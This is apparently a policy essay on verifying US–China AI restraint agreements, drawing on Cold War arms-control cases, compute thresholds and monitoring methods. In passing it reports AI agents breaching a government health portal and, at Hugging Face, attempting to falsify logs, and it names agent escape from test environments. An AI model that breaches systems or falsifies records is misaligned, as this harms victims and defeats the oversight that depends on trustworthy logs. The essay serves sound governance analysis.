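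York then imagined that Truman had followed his advisers' recommendation. In the worst case he considered plausible, the Soviets still held their tests on the dates they actually did. The August 1953 explosion would have alerted the Americans at once, because they could tell that it involved fusion. By then they would already have had a 500-kiloton ordinary atomic bomb, at least as powerful as the Soviet device. With better computers and more theoretical work than in 1950, they could have tested a true hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956, about when the Soviets did. York thought it more likely that the Soviets would have taken until 1957 or 1958 to test theirs, since they would have had no American explosion to prove that a better design existed and no fallout to study.

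Even without inspectors, the 1953 test would also have exposed a breach of Fermi and Rabi's pledge, giving 27 months' warning before the Soviet Union had the weapon that the pledge was meant to prevent.

York's reconstruction assumes that an American crash programme in 1953 would have gone about as well as the real one did in 1950, which nobody can check. He also wrote before the Soviet archives opened, and thought that both countries had begun serious work at about the same time. A president who had renounced the bomb would also have had to explain any Soviet lead, however short, to Senator McMahon. Even so, the advocates had proved only that Stalin would not hold back. They also needed to show that a late start would be disastrous before they could conclude that the United States had to begin in 1950, and York's evidence suggests that it probably would not have been.

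### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced that the Soviet Union had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Within weeks the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, made the claim hard to doubt. According to CIA (1975), the "missile gap" controversy began with the intelligence estimate that followed. In that estimate, analysts concluded that Soviet missile testing had an extremely high priority and might already be a crash programme.

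The analysts were right about the test. They then had to estimate how many missiles the Russians would build, with very little evidence. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took advantage of this by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He wanted Americans to believe it because a large imaginary force could deter them almost as well as a real one, without the expense.

In 1960 the agencies re-examined all their evidence, according to the estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, and still could not agree. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a top secret memorandum, sets out the forecasts that each made that year of Soviet missiles ready on their launchers:

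| Forecaster | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles built in reply, gave the highest estimates. The Army and the Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. This doesn't prove that anyone was dishonest, but there was so little evidence that analysts could choose among many assumptions, and each service had a motive to find some more convincing than others.

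Some evidence suggested that all the estimates of Soviet missiles were too high. By April 1960 a working group from several agencies had searched for launch sites and found only one in operation, the test range at Tyuratam. President Dwight Eisenhower had seen photographs from U-2 spy planes and doubted that there was a missile gap, but he couldn't defend himself by publishing secret pictures. John F. Kennedy won the presidency that autumn after campaigning on the gap.

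In September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25, in the National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They now had pictures from the first spy satellites, intercepted signals and secret human sources. The CIA's forecast had been 6 to 15 times too high, and even the Army and Navy had guessed at least twice the real number. The agencies had overestimated the weapon that most frightened Americans, but the same evidence strongly supported their earlier estimate of medium-range missiles, which could reach Western Europe.

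Kennedy's administration made the correction public in October 1961, when Roswell Gilpatric, a senior Pentagon official, described America's overwhelming nuclear superiority in a speech. The United States kept building missiles, however, and by 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos and hundreds of other missiles on submarines. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary throughout those years, said in a speech that year that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known Soviet plans more accurately. He had planned for what the Soviet Union could build in future as well as what it already had. He also acknowledged that the Soviet build-up of the 1960s was partly a reaction to the American one.

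Good intelligence disproved the claim that the Russians were ahead, but the policy of building more missiles continued. Officials who had wanted more missiles because the Russians were ahead could want them in 1962 because the Russians might catch up. By then the factories and contracts were also in place, and Congress expected the missiles.

### Biological weapons, 1969 to 1992

Richard Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence. He didn't wait for a Soviet promise. American officials knew little about the Soviet programme, and their reasons for giving up the weapons didn't depend on it. Germs were slow and unpredictable on a battlefield, and the United States could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. American development also risked showing poorer countries how to make a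 cheap weapon of mass destruction.

Nixon then supported a treaty that would also restrict the Soviet Union, the Biological Weapons Convention. It opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful or protective purpose. It includes no inspections. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

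The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially worked on vaccines and other medical products. Together with military laboratories, the network eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but tanks for growing bacteria look much the same whether they are used to make vaccines or weapons.

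The clearest warning about the Soviet biological weapons programme was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the US government asked for an explanation, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

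Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat who moved to America in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was a deception and assumed they were keeping up with a secret American programme. Neither side could see inside the other's laboratories. But the belief also suited people whose careers depended on the work, so Alibek's account is weak evidence that inspections would have stopped the Soviet programme, though they would at least have deprived its supporters of an argument.

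Washington had trusted a promise that it could not check, and the Soviet Union broke it on a vast scale for almost twenty years. Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons holds up better than the treaty. His advisers had judged that the United States was safer without the weapons whatever Moscow did, and the discovery of Biopreparat gave no later president a reason to want them back. The Soviet breach still exposed people everywhere to the risk of another leak like the one in Sverdlovsk. If Washington had known about the breach, it could have prepared vaccines and pressed Moscow much earlier.

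### Commercial hacking, 2015 to 2018

By 2015 American companies had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing their designs and business plans to benefit Chinese competitors. The United States had indicted five Chinese military officers in 2014, and President Barack Obama was preparing sanctions when President Xi Jinping arrived for a state visit. On 25 September 2015 the two leaders announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to give its companies an advantage. Obama said he would judge the pledge by whether actions followed.

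He could do so to some extent, because security companies that protect corporate networks see many of the intrusions. In June 2016 one of them, FireEye, reported that break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked had fallen by about 90% in two years. This was much better evidence than any American president had about Soviet laboratories.

The fall had begun in the middle of 2014, however, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have been its main cause, though it could still have helped to keep the numbers low. FireEye's analysts pointed to several possible causes. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which would have stopped officers from hacking for private profit. The indictments and the threat of sanctions had made the theft riskier. Some groups may also have switched to fewer, better hidden attacks, in which case the count overstated the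 improvement.

The pledge's wording also made violations hard to verify. Ordinary espionage remained allowed, so a Chinese agency could break into an American aircraft manufacturer to learn about a fighter jet, and would violate the pledge only if it acted to help a Chinese company. The manufacturer's security engineers could see that someone had copied the files, but not what happened to them in China.

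American officials concluded that China had gone back to commercial theft. The US Trade Representative accused it in a March 2018 report of continuing the practice, and in November Rob Joyce, a senior National Security Agency official, said China was well outside the agreement's limits. In December the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies. Beijing denied the accusations. The trade representative's report calls for some caution because it was used to justify tariffs, but Joyce and the prosecutors had their own sources and reached a similar view.

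If they were right, China complied at least partly for a year or two, when a breach risked sanctions and the two governments were still on fairly good terms. By 2018 they were in a trade war, and China had less to lose by breaking the pledge. American officials who now say the Obama-era cyber deals put American companies at a disadvantage are referring to the breach. The quieter period before it was also a benefit, even if the pledge was only part of the cause.

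### Seeing what the rival does

The four cases differ most in what American officials could observe.

| Case | Claim or assumption about the rival | What Washington could observe | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb | Moscow will build it whatever we do | A test, but not the research before it | Work had begun in 1948; the first true hydrogen bomb came in 1955 |
| Missile gap | Moscow will soon have far more missiles | Very little at first, then the launch sites | 10 to 25 launchers, against forecasts of 50 to 200 |
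| Biological weapons | Moscow will keep the convention | Buildings, but not their purpose | A large secret programme |
| Commercial hacking | Beijing will stop the theft | Intrusions, but seldom the use of what was stolen | Fewer intrusions, then a breach according to Washington |

When officials had little evidence, they believed what they feared or hoped. Within about fifteen years, they overestimated the Soviet missile force and then put too much faith in Soviet compliance with the biological weapons treaty. General suspicion of the Soviet Union would have prevented the second mistake but made the first one worse. Satellites corrected the missile error because launch sites of that period were large, stayed in one place and had only one use, but they could not correct the error about biological weapons.

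Better observation made the claims more accurate but had much less effect on policy. Truman ordered the hydrogen bomb although his own experts expected to be able to detect a Soviet test, and Kennedy built his missiles after the missile gap had disappeared. In both cases Congress and the armed services wanted the weapon for reasons that better intelligence would not have changed. Good evidence about a rival can help a government that is unsure what to do, but a government that has already decided tends to replace a failed claim with another.

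The harm from misjudging a rival also depended on how much the policy relied on the rival's restraint. Nixon could risk being deceived because he had given up weapons that his advisers thought the country did not need. The majority on Oppenheimer's committee made a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb. A president who dismantled the nuclear arsenal because of a Soviet promise would have left the country much more vulnerable if the promise was false.

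Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and these four are not a random sample. Historians know them well because each involved a fateful decision, an intelligence failure or a betrayal. When both sides quietly show restraint, there are fewer defectors and documents to learn from, so a list of famous cases probably makes promises look less reliable than they are. A different list could include the 1972 treaty on missile defences, which the Soviet Union mostly kept. American satellites found its most serious violation, a radar station near Krasnoyarsk, in 1983, years before the station could have operated. That case would support the point about observation but make Moscow look more trustworthy.

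In all four cases, the United States was judging a communist government far more secretive than its own, and the participants had learned from earlier episodes. Officials who had been embarrassed by Sputnik, for example, were bound to guess high about missiles. Nobody can test how events would have gone with a signed pledge in 1950 or inspectors in 1972, so every judgment about what would otherwise have happened, including York's and Sakharov's, is an informed guess.

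These cases are more useful for disproving general claims than for proving them. Biopreparat shows that a government may sign a ban and then break it, and the missile gap shows that assuming the worst about a rival is not always safe. How either case applies to AI depends on whether current verification methods would make a forbidden training run easy to detect, like a missile silo, or leave it easy to disguise, like weapons work in a vaccine plant.

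## Could a promise to hold back on AI be checked?

A promise to hold back on AI could be checked in part. A very large training run needs so many chips and so much electricity that a rival would probably notice it. Smaller runs are much easier to miss, and a promise to keep people involved in military decisions gives outsiders almost nothing to observe. Engineers are developing ways to check what a data centre is doing without exposing its owner's secrets, but the tests under way in 2026 covered racks of computers, not whole data centres.

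### What a breach would leave behind

Governments might promise several kinds of restraint, and a breach of each would leave different traces.

| Promise | Traces of a breach | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a set size | Thousands of chips, a building to house them and months of heavy electricity use | Satellite analysts, power companies, chip suppliers, staff |
| No model above a set level of ability | The model itself | Someone who can test it |
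| No public release of dangerous models | Copies on the internet | Anyone |
| A person takes part in military decisions | Records inside command systems | Hardly anyone outside the armed forces concerned |
| Prompt reports of serious incidents | Damage to a victim, or only the company's own logs | The victim, or staff |

A limit on the size of training runs is the easiest to check, but Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call it an imprecise way to reduce danger. They expect much of the danger to come from what developers do with a model after its main training, and they expect better algorithms to make dangerous runs possible with less compute. A limit on ability, such as a ban on models that can break into well-defended networks unaided, would address the danger directly but is harder to check. Two models trained with the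 same amount of compute can differ greatly in ability, and nobody can see the difference from outside, so someone has to test the model and the company has to prove that the model it hands over is the one it uses.

Amodei's suggested "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be even harder to observe. A company can run its research agents on the same chips as the agents that serve its customers, so the building and its electricity use would look the same whichever agents were running.

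Publishing a model's weights is a breach that everyone can see. But a developer that keeps a model from the public can still use it internally or give it to the armed forces.

When an AI agent harms outsiders, the victims may report it. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. When an agent misbehaves only inside its own company, the evidence is in logs and in what employees remember. Logs alone are not enough, because an agent may try to falsify them, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July reportedly did.

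### How much compute a forbidden run needs

Developers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. The most powerful systems of 2024 took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024). Suppose two governments ban much larger training runs and one secretly starts a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

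If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of the maximum for Nvidia's H100 chip, the run's 5 × 10²⁶ operations take 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds. Finishing in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, takes about 145,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the site draws about 200 megawatts (MW). The table applies the same assumptions to other sizes.

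| Size of run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 145,000 | 200 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 400 MW |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is therefore about twenty times too large to escape notice easily, but a run as large as the biggest of 2024 fits in a building that analysts might overlook. Someone breaking the promise could use fewer chips for longer, but the larger run would take four years on 10,000 chips, far too slow for a race measured in months.

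Better algorithms will make checking harder. If they halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that now needs 200 MW will need less than 10 MW in four to five years. If they cut it to a third every year, that will take less than three years. More efficient chips would shorten both periods. A treaty could lower its limit to keep up, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller sites.

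Draft treaties set very different limits. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set a numerical limit. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, both from 2025, would ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and require a licence above 10²⁵. Another proposal would ban runs above 10²⁵. The strictest, a draft agreement by Scher and others to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². Three chips could complete a run of 10²² FLOP in 100 days, and so few chips could not be found from the air, so this draft would move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored buildings.

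*A Narrow Path* would also ban any group of connected chips that can do more than 10¹⁹ operations per second, roughly the top speed of 10,000 H100s. At 40% of that speed, the chips would need almost eight years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. The speed limit would restrict developers much sooner than the limit on total training computation. It is also easier to check, because inspectors can measure speed by counting chips, without knowing what the chips have calculated.

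### Four things an inspector has to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divide the task into four parts. An inspector must establish that

- the chips really did the work their owner declared;
- the declared work obeys the rules;
- the known data centres did no other large jobs;
- the country has no hidden data centres.

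A government that wants to cheat will do so where inspections are weakest. Excellent monitoring equipment in every declared data centre does little good if the government also has a secret one.

Methods differ in what they show, how ready they are and what secrets they expose.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres | In use | Few |
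| Power records | Large, steady users of electricity | Usable if power companies cooperate | Customers' electricity use |
| Chip counts and supply records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Partial | Sales and customers |
| Location checks on chips | Whether a chip is roughly where its owner says | Designs exist | Sites of data centres |
| Usage records on chips | Which code and data produced a model | Limited versions, not secure against a state | Models and data, if the security fails |
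| Inspections | Equipment, seals and signs of tampering | Ready for simple checks | Layout and hardware |
| Network taps and power sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for what the chips did | Early trials | Data passing between chips |
| Re-running parts of the training | Whether a model was produced as declared | Research and early trials | Models, data and code, unless the site is secure |
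| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything the staff know | Ready | Whatever staff say beyond the agreed questions |
| Intelligence | All of these, without the other side's consent | In use | The agencies' own sources |

Baker and colleagues group the more promising methods into six layers: security features inside chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. They think each layer could check compliance on its own with enough development. If three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a breach, and their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 87.5%. Failures are rarely completely unrelated, because a government that corrupts one layer will try to corrupt the others, but each attempt involves more people who might reveal it.

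### Finding data centres and counting chips

Analysts recognise a data centre mainly by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate 1 kilowatt of heat per H100 chip, so a site with 10,000 chips produces about 10 MW. It needs large cooling towers or water chillers, which look out of place on a small building. A 1 MW site, with about 1,000 chips, can use the kind of chillers found at hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit in a shipping container.

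The 10 MW threshold comes from a single study, in which a computer program found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the estimate assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state could possibly hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the upper end would be difficult.

Power records help confirm a suspicion, because data centres use a large and almost constant amount of electricity. But so do aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and there are probably between 335 and 1,325 ordinary data centres above 10 MW. Inspectors would therefore still need to visit the sites they identify from the records.

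Counting AI chips is one way to check such a promise, and it doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. Only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, only ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced chips. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record every new chip and follow it to a declared data centre.

They would have much more trouble with the chips that companies have already sold. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for after a thorough search. In the example above, a million chips would be enough for almost seven forbidden runs at once. The missing chips are probably scattered among many owners, but supply records cannot prove it.

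Smuggling and rental make the records less reliable. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with helping to send restricted Nvidia chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI*. He has pleaded not guilty. A White House official also accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips remotely through Thailand. An inspector could confirm that the chips were in Thailand, as recorded, and still not know who was using them.

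Timed messages could also help to prove where a chip is. A server at a known place sends a message, and the chip replies with a digital signature that only it can produce. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This could show that a chip has left the country where its owner declared it, but not what the chip is calculating.

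### Looking inside a data centre

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector standing next to a computer learns almost nothing about its calculations without special tools. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed an influential early design with three measures that work together. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights. The developer keeps enough training records to show inspectors how it arrived at those weights. Inspectors also monitor the chip supply so that nobody can collect a large number of chips that lack these controls.

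Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 5% of a company's declared chips took part in a forbidden run, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. This assumes that the snapshots are genuine and that the forbidden run used declared chips.

Inspectors check the training records by repeating random stretches of the training with the same code and data and seeing whether they get approximately the same weights. Repeating even a thousandth of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run would take 145 chips 100 days. A dishonest developer might also invent records of training that never took place, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such forgeries as an unsolved problem.

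The records contain a company's most valuable property. Inspectors could therefore work in a small, jointly guarded data centre, where they control the computers and the company controls what information leaves. They might leave with only a "pass" or "fail" result. Cryptography can provide similar protection. As Lawfare explains, one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is genuine without showing the data. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this in confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

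But such protection depends on the hardware being secure. Baker and colleagues report that researchers and the manufacturers found 55 flaws in Intel's and AMD's security technologies of this kind in 2024. A government would also have to trust chips that its rival may have designed or built. Replacing four million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate monitoring devices avoid some of these problems, because companies can add them to existing chips and both sides can examine the designs. Network taps copy a sample of the data that chips exchange, and inspectors compare it with the declared work. Power sensors can show when chips use more electricity than the declared work requires. These measurements are imprecise, and a 5% error at a company with a million chips could hide the work of 50,000 chips, enough for about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. *A system overview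 for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system built around network taps that would not need any chips that both sides trust.

The first trials are under way. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the company's own pilot, which uses network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats some of the chips' calculations. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted racks of H100 servers with monitoring equipment, which a government-funded team tries to defeat. Because the team controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures, this trial is more informative than a developer's demonstration. Amodo, however, makes such tools and has an interest in being optimistic about them. A rack holds a few dozen chips, so neither trial shows that the methods would work with 145,000.

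### Asking the people who know

Whistleblowers could expose a broken promise without any new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. If each of 300 employees had a 1% chance of reporting a forbidden training run, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be about 95%.

But employees are not independent of one another. A government that wants to cheat can choose loyal people, watch them closely and tell most of them nothing. Baker and colleagues suggest rewarding reports and holding regular private meetings between inspectors and staff, with questions narrow enough to protect trade secrets. China would have to accept such meetings on its territory, and American engineers would need legal protection for answering. AI may also make the method less useful, because a company whose models do most of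 the research needs fewer people.

Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other country's permission, by listening to communications, recruiting insiders and breaking into networks. But they cannot always show what they know without revealing how they learned it, as Eisenhower found during the missile gap controversy. A third country may not believe an accusation without evidence, and the accused government can dismiss it as propaganda.

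### How early a breach has to come to light

A check can be useful even if it doesn't catch a breach immediately. Suppose the United States and China both stop improving their models when the United States is six months ahead. China secretly resumes work, and Washington finds out three months later. If China has progressed at its normal speed, it has closed half the gap, and the United States is still three months ahead despite having kept its promise.

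This assumes that American companies can restart immediately. More generally, the remaining lead is L − s(d + r), where L is the original lead in months, d is the time to detection, r is the time needed to restart, and s is the cheating side's speed relative to normal progress.

| Original lead | Detection | Restart | Cheat's speed | Remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | None | Normal | 3 months |
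| 6 months | 3 months | 2 months | Normal | 1 month |
| 6 months | 3 months | 2 months | Half | 3.5 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 2 months | Double | Lost by 4 months |
| 4 months | 3 months | 2 months | Normal | Lost by 1 month |

A side that cheats would probably progress more slowly, because keeping the work secret means using fewer chips and people, though recursive self-improvement could speed it up. Inspectors would have to work much faster if the lead is about four months, as Epoch AI's comparison of open models suggests, than if it is a year or more, as Trump claims. The calculation also assumes that abilities improve smoothly, so it doesn't help if one secret breakthrough gives the cheating side a decisive advantage.

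The leader and the follower need different things from these checks. If the United States cheated for three months, China would be nine months behind instead of six, and detecting the cheating would not restore the lost time. China would therefore have good reason to demand faster detection than the United States needs, or some form of compensation.

How soon a breach is detected also depends on where it happens. A new 200 MW site takes time to build, so satellites may reveal it before training starts. But a company that already has a large data centre can switch it from permitted to forbidden work without any change visible from above. A check that took three months, as in the example, would catch a 100-day training run just before it finished. To catch it much sooner, inspectors would need continuous monitoring inside known data centres.

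### Human involvement in military decisions

A satellite photo of a drone can't show whether an officer or software chooses its targets, because the aircraft looks the same either way. A software update can also switch control from one to the other overnight. The evidence is in command systems, which are among the things armed forces guard most closely. An armed force could show a rival its records of human approvals, but those would also reveal how it chooses targets and how fast it can react.

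Measuring compute doesn't help much either. Baker and colleagues note that small AI systems may often be enough for narrow military purposes, so an army could automate a weapon without the large data centres that inspectors look for.

Even complete records might not show whether a person was meaningfully involved, since an approval looks the same on file whether or not the officer considered the target. During a war, an enemy might infer from the speed of the attacks that nobody could have judged each target, but by then the promise would already have failed. The Shenzhen understanding that Bessent announced has all of these problems, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would work.

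Governments could still exchange military rules, describe how they train officers and demonstrate that a system stops when a person withholds approval. These steps could expose a rule so vague that it permits almost anything, but they would not prove what happens in combat.

### The case that checks will never be good enough

Sceptics can accept the points above about large data centres and still oppose relying on a treaty. A 200 MW run is easy to find, but that helps only while dangerous models need that much power. Negotiating a treaty and building a monitoring system could take years, and by then a cheat might need only a few megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten themselves conclude that, as the required compute falls, the search for hidden sites is the part of the system most likely to fail.

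Research into better algorithms is even harder to police, because a new idea can start with a few people and a small experiment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a draft agreement that would restrict such research as well as chips. Inspectors could watch the major laboratories, but under a broad ban they would have to judge which research is forbidden, and researchers can do some of that work almost anywhere.

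Proving that something has not happened is also harder than proving that it has. A company can show inspectors one permitted training run, but a government has to convince its rival that there is no forbidden run anywhere in the country. The more access it grants, the more it reveals about its industry and defences. Both countries would have to accept this exposure before knowing whether the verification system worked.

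Neither country has set up institutions to do the checking. Chinese regulators may inspect the training data and algorithms of public AI services, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, but no outside evaluator has a permanent role in a Chinese laboratory. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that Beijing has no agency with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. In the United States, no federal law requires developers to report safety incidents, as Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* points out, and the government's main AI testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's institute.

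Finally, detecting a breach doesn't force anyone to stop. A government that finds one can resume its own work, impose sanctions or threaten sabotage, but each option has drawbacks. If it is unwilling to use any of them, its rival can cheat openly.

#### What supporters reply

The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* is more hopeful, even though it makes deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. It concludes that governments could check some agreements with existing hardware, and that, with a serious effort, checks on AI development in data centres appear possible within a few years.

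Baker and colleagues see checks as a way to watch the most advanced systems and give governments time to prepare defences before others can build the same thing. They don't claim that checks could hold back a given capability forever. If a limit delays a model that is good at hacking by three years, engineers have that long to repair the software it would attack. The sceptics are right that the visible threshold will fall, but this matters less if the treaty only has to delay a capability.

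The methods are also immature partly because few people have funded them. One group of projects on secure monitoring hardware received $4.1 million in 2024, about the price of 137 H100 chips at $30,000 each. More funding might not produce a solution, but the current state of the technology is weak evidence about what a large programme could achieve.

At least some researchers on both sides are interested in verification. On 24 November, twelve researchers, including Chinese, American and British specialists, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They discuss checks based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and stress that the methods vary in maturity and need further testing. They don't speak for their governments, but the Chinese researchers' involvement matters because Beijing is unlikely to trust devices that only Americans have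 designed and tested.

The replies are convincing for very large runs in known data centres, provided both governments allow monitoring equipment inside. They are much weaker for small hidden sites and for algorithmic research. A system ready "within a few years" would also come too late for the danger that Amodei expected within six to twelve months of September 2026.

### What governments can do without reliable checks

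War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* notes that the dialogue and incident channel announced in September have no verification or enforcement. It recommends judging them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other and avoid escalating by mistake.

Notification still requires preparation. In mid-November the incident mechanism was not yet working, and officials relied mainly on direct contact between senior figures, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Officials can improve the mechanism without agreeing on inspections, for example by appointing technical staff on each side and practising with invented incidents.

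Each government can also adopt limits that benefit it whatever the other does, such as better containment of AI agents. IFP recommends that Congress require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and disclose how they manage the risks of automated AI research. It also recommends giving the American testing centre at least $84 million a year. These domestic measures don't depend on a promise from Beijing, and they would create some of the records and expertise that a later agreement would need.

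A more ambitious pact might specify in advance what would trigger a response. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, and argues that such a pact would not require trust. Each side would still need some way to learn that an agreed warning sign, such as an agent escaping from a test environment, had occurred in the other's laboratory.

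In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the US government fund verification technology before it decides whether to slow AI development. They are unsure whether the benefits of a slowdown would outweigh its drawbacks. But if one becomes necessary, officials will need tested equipment, which they cannot develop in the few weeks of a crisis. The research would cost some money, but it may also help the government enforce export controls, even if a slowdown is never needed.

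## Have claims about China changed American policy?

Claims about China have changed some American decisions on AI, but the Trump administration has more often used them to justify what it already wanted to do. The best evidence that they changed a decision is an executive order on testing. Trump cancelled it in May 2026, citing the American lead over China, and signed it in June with the testing period cut from 90 days to 30. Chip policy suggests the claims served as justification, because officials cited American leadership in AI when they opened the way for sales of advanced chips to China in January, and again when they restricted Chinese companies' access to chips abroad in November.

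Timing helps show whether a claim about China influenced a decision or was only used to justify it, since a claim cannot have caused a decision that came before it. Checking whether the decision is consistent with the claim also helps. A government that really fears losing its lead should object most to the rules that would delay it most, and should be reluctant to sell its rival the means to catch up.

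| Decision | China's part in the stated reasons | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Biden's AI order, January 2025 | Implied, in a call for American "dominance" | A campaign promise from 2024 |
| Sale of H200 chips, December 2025 | Leadership in AI, as a reason to sell | Nvidia's lobbying, the trade truce, revenue |
| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | A race with "adversaries" | Companies' dislike of varying state rules |
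| Testing order, May and June 2026 | The lead, as a reason to cancel the first version | Industry objections |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Little | The July break-ins, the coming election |
| Rule on rented chips, November 2026 | Chinese use of American chips abroad | The scandal at Nvidia |
| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | An understanding with Xi | Election defeat, technology outages |

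### The orders of 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. Three days later he signed a replacement that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" but did not name China. Republicans had promised the repeal in their July 2024 platform, saying that Biden's order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. DeepSeek's model, which Trump called a wake-up call, did not frighten investors until 27 January, a week after the repeal. A general wish to stay ahead may have contributed to the repeal, but news from China did not.

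The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, was far more explicit. It opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and recommends more than 90 actions, including fewer regulations and faster permits for data centres. But the administration evidently thought a country could race and test its models at the same time, because the plan also recommends government evaluations of frontier models for security risks, and research into making AI systems easier to understand and control.

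The effort to block state AI laws fits the claim about China less well. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump continued the effort, writing in November that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us". In December he signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of broadband funds. The order describes a race with "adversaries", but the state law it singles out is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination in automated decisions such as hiring and lending. Complying with that law might cost companies money, but it would hardly slow the training of a frontier model. Companies would also have the same reason to dislike fifty sets of rules if China had no AI industry.

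### Ninety days or thirty

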